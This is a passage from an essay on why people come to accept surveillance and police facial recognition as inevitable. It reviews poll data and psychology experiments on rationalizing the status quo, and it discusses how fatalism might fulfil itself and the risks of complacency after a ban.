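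Lina Dencik and Jonathan Cable (2017) studied attitudes to government surveillance in Britain after Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass spying by intelligence agencies. People in their focus groups were uneasy about the surveillance but felt they knew too little about it and had no control over it. Dencik and Cable called this surveillance realism, meaning that people come to treat surveillance as a fact of life and find it hard to imagine society without it. In *Data disaffection*, Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025) argued that institutions as well as individuals come to accept the accumulation of data as inevitable.

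The feeling is common in the United States, where 73% of the 5,101 adults the Pew Research Center polled in May 2023 said they had little or no control over the data companies collect about them, and 79% said the same of the government. But 72% wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data. A fatalist would have no reason to want that, because they would expect regulation to change nothing.

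The two answers are compatible because they concern different actions. One person who reads privacy settings carefully has almost no effect on an industry, so it is reasonable to stop bothering, whereas a law binds the whole industry. The survey questions about control mostly measure what people think they can do alone. People can be right to feel powerless alone and still be wrong to think that a city or a country is powerless too.

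Opinion on police facial recognition is also less settled than talk of inevitability suggests. In a Pew survey of more than 10,000 American adults in November 2021, 46% thought widespread police use would be a good idea for society, 27% thought it would be a bad one and 27% weren't sure. Some of the people who don't resist it therefore approve of it rather than feel resigned to it.

Resignation can also come from overestimating how hard it is to refuse. In *Can We Opt Out of Facial Recognition Technology?*, the writer Nicholas Russell (2025) described queuing in September 2025 at an American airport where a camera checks each traveller's face. A sign said that passengers could decline, but Russell had always complied, assuming that refusal would mean delay and trouble. Then a man ahead declined, and the officer scanned his boarding pass and moved on. Russell did the same and found it easy,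 but doubted that such small refusals would add up to much. They are also possible only where the rules include a right to refuse, which people walking past a police camera van in Croydon do not have.

### Whether people come to like what they can't avoid

If seeing a technology as inevitable made people approve of it, talk of inevitability would win over some critics as well as discourage others. Psychologists have tested the general idea using elections, tuition fees and driving laws rather than surveillance.

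Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, approached 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university campus in California in the week before the 2000 presidential election. Each person read one of five forecasts from a supposed panel of experts, ranging from a clear victory for Al Gore to a clear victory for George W. Bush, and then rated how desirable each presidency would be. Republicans rated either candidate's presidency as more desirable when the forecast gave him a better chance of winning. Democrats showed the same pattern for Gore, and a weaker, borderline one for Bush. People with no party affiliation didn't change their ratings. But people can also infer from a forecast how others are voting, so some may have been following the crowd.

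To remove that possibility, the researchers told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was a rise or a cut, and either very large or very small. Students disliked a large rise somewhat less when it was more likely, though they didn't come to want it, and they rated a large cut as less desirable when it was less likely. Likelihood had no such effect on ratings of small changes. Each of the 12 versions of the question went to only about 17 students.

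*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) found that certainty matters more than likelihood. The researchers told 76 students that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some students also read that a law to lower the limits would definitely take effect, and others that it would take effect if officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who had read only about safety, those told the law was certain favoured lower limits more, and those told it was probable favoured them less, though the second difference was borderline significant overall. Both effects came from students who drove often.

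A second experiment, with 258 American adults, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. People who read that a ban was certain in the United States cared less about using their phones at the wheel, while those who read that there was a small chance officials would vote it down cared more. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India. The researchers suggested that this might help explain the uprisings then spreading across the Middle East. People may put up with a regime that seems permanent, and turn against it after seeing a similar one fall.

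These experiments conflict somewhat, since an 80% chance of higher fees softened opinion in 2002, while a probable but uncertain law hardened it in 2012. This is possibly because a law takes away a freedom, while a fee rise only makes something more expensive. The difference could also be due to chance, since the groups in both papers were small.

The same team later found that attention also affects how people react. In Laurin, Kay and colleagues' (2013) *Response to restrictive policies*, people reacted favourably to a restrictive policy when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they were too mentally occupied to think about it.

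### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, looked at three real changes on either side of the day they took effect.

| Change | People surveyed | Result once it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles, 2014 | 29 residents before, 50 others after | More favourable to the ban |
| Ontario's ban on smoking in parks and on patios, 2015 | 127 smokers before, 121 others after | Recalled having smoked less in the places now forbidden |
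| Donald Trump's inauguration, 2017 | 621 Americans, three times | More favourable to his presidency |

The sample sizes come from Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, and the first is far too small to prove much. The smokers had all described their habits in an earlier survey. Those who answered again after the ban began remembered smoking less in the forbidden places than they had first reported, while those who answered again just before it began did not change their account.

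The Trump study is the strongest of the three, because Laurin followed the same people and registered the analysis plan in advance. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, even people who had preferred another candidate showed the pattern. Laurin concluded that polls taken before a new policy takes effect will overestimate later opposition to it.

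Other evidence fits Laurin's theory less well. Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears (2022), in *Brexit and Trump*, surveyed 313 British voters within two weeks of the 2016 Brexit referendum. Remain voters were still far less favourable to the result than Leave voters. But without a survey from before the vote, nobody can tell whether their opposition had softened a little, which is all the theory predicts.

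Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the 2002 or 2012 experiments. Those experiments rest partly on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of acting against them. When 39 laboratories repeated a classic experiment on the theory with about 4,900 people, the main predicted effect did not appear. The researchers warned in Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues' (2024) *When Replication Fails* that one failed replication does not disprove the theory. The result is still a reason to treat small studies in this field with caution.

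### How far this carries over to surveillance

The effect, if real, probably helps whichever side's policy is in force. Two of Laurin's three cases were bans. A city that bans face searches could expect some opponents of the ban to mind it less a week later, just as a city that switches on cameras could expect some critics to relent.

The effect is likely to be weaker for facial recognition, for several reasons. The changes Laurin studied each took effect on an announced day, while face scanning usually spreads one van or doorbell at a time. People also became more favourable only towards things that affected them personally, and many people who walk past a police camera never think about it again. The 2013 result suggests they would tolerate the cameras partly because nothing draws their attention to them, which is not the same as approving of them. Most of the studies measured opinions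 within days, but entrenchment takes years. Familiarity did not stop San Diego's council from voting to remove its licence-plate cameras about three years after approving them.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons counted a restriction as less than absolute if it was temporary, hard to enforce or in danger of repeal. That describes many of the American bans on facial recognition. If their result holds outside the laboratory, police officers would resent a ban with an expiry date most, because they could still hope it would end. A permanent ban might provoke less resistance after the first few weeks. This is speculative, since no one has tested it on police, but it is a further argument against sunset clauses, which already make a ban easier to lose.

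### Whether talk of inevitability fulfils itself

Some evidence from other fields supports the idea that the fatalist's prediction could come true because people believe it. *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* argues that forecasts can change how people see the economy and so bring about the behaviour they predict. It also cites a 1994 study by Ansolabehere and Iyengar, in which television reports of election polls moved voters towards the candidate who was ahead.

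An example shows how this could work for a ban. Suppose 100 residents of a town oppose a plan for police cameras, and the council will drop the plan if at least 50 of them come to a hearing. Twenty will come regardless. The other 80 don't want to waste an evening, so they will come only if they expect at least 40 people to be there. If everybody expects 20 people, only 20 come and the cameras go up. If everybody expects 100, all 100 come and the plan fails. Only the expectations differ at the start, and each turns out to be correct.

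The fatalists in this town would seem to have been right, but only because people believed them. They claimed the outcome would be the same whatever anyone did, yet it would have been different if 30 more people had turned up.

The example also shows when talk of inevitability can't be self-fulfilling. If 40 residents were sure to come, the rest would have no reason to stay away once they knew it, so pessimism couldn't last beyond the first hearing. If the council ignored hearings, attendance wouldn't matter, so expectations wouldn't either. Federal immigration agents used face scanning in Minneapolis despite the city's ban, and more hopeful residents would not have stopped them. The argument that fatalism fulfils itself is therefore strongest for local decisions that a modest number of people can swing, and weak for national security agencies and for software that circulates freely online.

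Calling a technology inevitable may also backfire. When Sir Mark Rowley treated the use of live facial recognition as settled, Parliament had not yet legislated and campaigners were planning an appeal. In the 2012 experiments, people told that a restriction was likely but not certain opposed it more firmly. Presenting a disputed policy as settled might therefore create opponents.

Researchers could test this directly with residents of a city that is considering facial recognition. They could tell one group that police use is growing and another that several cities have removed or refused it, both of which are true, and tell a third group nothing. They would then record what people thought and whether they wrote to a councillor. If 10% of people would normally write, the researchers would need about 700 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 15%, roughly 40 times as many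 as read each version of the tuition question.

As Sally Wyatt complained, determinism also relieves the makers and users of a technology of responsibility. This happens whatever the public believes. A police chief who thinks every force will have live facial recognition cameras within five years has less reason to ask whether their own force needs them, and may sign a contract that makes the forecast slightly more likely to come true.

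### The danger of celebrating too soon

People who celebrate each reversal risk becoming complacent instead. A reader who concluded from the reversals Leslie listed in 2020 that the problem was under control would have stopped watching just when it became important. A San Francisco officer asked another agency to run searches within a year of the city's ban taking effect, and IBM returned to police face matching about three years after it withdrew.

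The evidence that celebration causes neglect is only circumstantial, because nobody seems to have measured whether campaigners relax after a win. News of a victory can also encourage people to take part. In the example of the hearing, a victory elsewhere is what would persuade the 80 hesitant residents to come, and the 2012 paper makes the same point in its remark about toppled regimes. Campaigners would lose this way of persuading people if they stopped reporting their successes for fear of complacency. They can reduce that risk by also reporting what happened afterwards.

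The Idle Argument contains both a hopeful and a gloomy form of fatalism. Under its first premise, seeing a doctor is pointless because the patient will recover anyway, and under its second, because recovery is impossible. Chrysippus's reply applies to both. If a ban lasts, it will probably be because people keep checking that it is followed, as journalists did in Minneapolis when they read through the county's search log.
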